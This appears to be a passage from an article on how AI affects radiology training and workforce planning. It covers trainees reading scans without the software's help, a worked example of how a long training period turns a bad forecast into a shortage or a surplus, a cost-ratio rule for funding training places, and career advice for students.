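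Wu proposes that trainees interpret each scan before they see the software's answer, and then compare the two. She would also show them cases in which the software failed, and use AI to find patterns in each trainee's own mistakes. The approach is easy to try, but the hospital loses the time the software would have saved on those scans. Nobody has yet shown how many scans a trainee needs to read without AI. Wu calls for research on whether AI in training programs improves accuracy or affects trainees' independence.

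The same remedy would suit other professions. A junior accountant could work through a set of accounts before looking at the software's version, and a junior developer could look for a fault before asking a model. But most employers, unlike teaching hospitals, don't receive public money to let beginners work slowly.

### How long training turns a bad forecast into a shortage or a glut

Radiology training takes so long that planners find out about a mistake years after making it. Suppose a country has 1,000 radiologists, training takes six years, and each year 40 radiologists retire and 40 newly trained ones start. Planners believe a forecast that AI will soon read scans, so they admit no trainees for three years. In the fourth year they realise their mistake and admit 60 a year instead of 40.

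The shortage first appears in the seventh year, when the first missing class should have started work. The country is then 40 radiologists short, and by the ninth year it is 120 short. From the tenth year, the larger classes reduce the gap by 20 a year, so it closes in the fifteenth. The three-year pause causes eight years of shortage, starting three years after planners correct the mistake.

The opposite mistake takes just as long to correct. Suppose planners keep admitting 40 trainees a year and software cuts the number needed by 120 in the seventh year. Even if they stop admissions at once, six classes are already in training, so the surplus stays at 120 until the twelfth year and disappears in the fifteenth.

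The surplus is larger in total over those eight years, so a long training period alone is no reason to prefer training too many. The reason to prefer it is that a shortage hurts patients, who wait for diagnoses, while a surplus mainly hurts radiologists, through lower pay and fewer jobs, and wastes some public money. Surplus radiologists can also work fewer hours, retire early or clear a backlog of scans. In a shortage, hospitals can do little except pay for overtime, use outside companies or recruit from other countries that may be short of radiologists themselves.

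A planner can turn this into a rule. An extra training place is worthwhile if

chance that the radiologist will be needed > cost of a surplus radiologist ÷ (cost of a surplus radiologist + cost of a missing one)

If a missing radiologist does three times as much harm as a surplus one, a training place is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing that person is above 25 per cent. The ratio of three is only an illustration, but to justify stopping training altogether, a planner would have to be nearly certain of the forecast or think that shortages do very little harm.

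The British shortfall makes a surplus even less likely. It is about as large as the saving in radiologists' hours that Langlotz expects from AI over five years, so even if the number of scans stopped growing, AI would have to save more hours than that to leave the country with too many radiologists.

Beger and colleagues advise planners to prepare for a range of outcomes and to stop assuming that the number of radiologists must rise in step with the number of scans. That means changing admissions gradually and reviewing them every year against waiting times, vacancies and pay. Planners could also make it easier for radiologists to retrain in procedures or ultrasound, which would make a surplus less harmful.

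### Advice for students

A student weighs these risks differently than a country does, because a surplus of workers that does the country little harm can leave one person without a career. Beger and colleagues recommend skills that would be useful in all three of their forecasts: deep knowledge of one subspecialty, hands-on procedures, competence with AI and good working relationships with other doctors. The advice is sensible, but if every trainee specialises in procedures, those jobs will become scarce too.

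Students choosing between occupations can ask how much of the work would remain if software did the main task well, whether people would buy more of the service if it became cheaper, who would be responsible for mistakes, and how long the training takes. The University of California, San Francisco is starting an 18-month programme for imaging technologists and pays the $15,000 cost for each trainee. Someone who trains for 18 months loses much less if a forecast turns out to be wrong than someone who trains for five years or more after medical school.

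Beginners in occupations without protected training places have reason to choose their first job carefully, because they will learn more where a senior colleague reviews their work and explains corrections than where they pass on what a model has written. Such jobs may become rarer, because a company that trains a beginner risks losing that person to a competitor, and AI has made beginners' work less valuable while they train. Governments that want enough senior developers and accountants in ten years may have to pay part of the cost of training, as Medicare does for medical residents in the United States.
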